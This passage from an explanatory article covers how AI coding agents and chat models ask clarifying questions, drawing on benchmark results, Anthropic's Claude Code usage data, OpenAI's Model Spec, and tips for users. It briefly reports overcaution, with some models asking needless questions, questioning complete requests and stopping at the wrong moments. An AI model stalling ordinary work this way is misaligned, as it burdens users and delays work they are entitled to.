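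The models also asked different things. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mainly about how the software should behave and how it was failing. When Qwen 3 Coder was required to ask, it asked six questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the code, and gained hardly any more information than the Sonnet models did. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

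These results may understate the value of asking, because the projects are public and a model may have learned the missing details in training. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly this way, which it couldn't do with a company's private code. But real users may be less helpful than the simulated one. The short issues also left out more than real vague issues usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

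Some missing facts matter much more than others. DialogGRPO gives the same immediate reward for any missing fact. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures how different kinds of missing information affect success on programming tasks, then uses the results to design the training.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions between real users and Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

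Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It stopped less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent) or to ask for missing passwords or other access (12 percent). When people interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32 percent). In some of those cases, they were probably answering questions the agent should have asked.

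The figures are consistent with an agent that asks more when it is less certain, but Anthropic points out that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude Code's planning mode may also affect how often it asks. To judge whether Claude stops at the right times, researchers would have to check which stops changed the result and which gaps the agent missed.

### What developers want models to do

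OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a rule much like the calculation above. A model should weigh how harmful a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. It should first look for the missing information in the conversation, files or the web. Unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear, it should normally attempt the task and state what information would improve the result.

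| Request | What the model should do |
|:--|:--|
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and shared memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless earlier conversations make it clear |
| Translate a program and output only code | Translate it, with any assumption in a comment |
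| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine |

Whether the model should ask before writing the card is debatable. OpenAI favors asking because a generic card wouldn't be much use, but a quick draft might help the user work out what to say. In the program example, a question could break the software that is waiting for code.

OpenAI often recommends that a model attempt the task and then ask a question, but VagueBench counts this as an answer. A low rate of asking first therefore doesn't prove that a model is violating that guidance. However, the request "Help me work on this article" is probably too vague for a useful attempt.

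The rules are stricter for actions that are hard to undo. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, the agent should suggest archiving the emails instead and show the user a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing. Before booking a business trip, it should confirm the plan and the budget.

Unlike many benchmarks, the *Model Spec* ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even one that comes with a warning. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Such rules are aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully follow them. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

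### What a user can do

A user can remove much of the guesswork by saying what the result is for, supplying facts the model can't look up, and inviting questions. Take this request:

> Write an email to my landlord about the heating.

A better version would be:

> Write an email to my landlord, Ms. Okafor. I want her to have the heating repaired this week, and I may need the email later as proof that I reported the problem. The radiators have been cold since Monday, November 30. I phoned her on Tuesday and left a message, but she hasn't replied. We get on well, so keep it friendly. If you're missing something that would change the email, ask me up to two questions first. Otherwise, write it and list your assumptions underneath.

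The dates and the phone call help most, because no model could guess them. The purpose helps the model decide what else belongs in the email. Since the user may need proof, the email should give the dates and perhaps ask for a written reply, though that request would seem stiff in a friendly note.

The invitation covers anything the user forgot. It allows only questions that would change the email and sets a limit, because Qwen3.5-27B, when given general permission to ask, questioned complete requests almost as often as vague ones. None of these studies tested this exact wording, and some models may ignore it, as Qwen 3 Coder ignored even the strong prompt. Including an important fact is therefore safer than relying on the model to ask for it.

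For questions about a document, the user can add that "the document doesn't say" is an acceptable answer. With an agent, it helps to name the actions that need approval, such as sending an email. If the model has already started from a wrong assumption, the user can start a new conversation with all the facts in one message.
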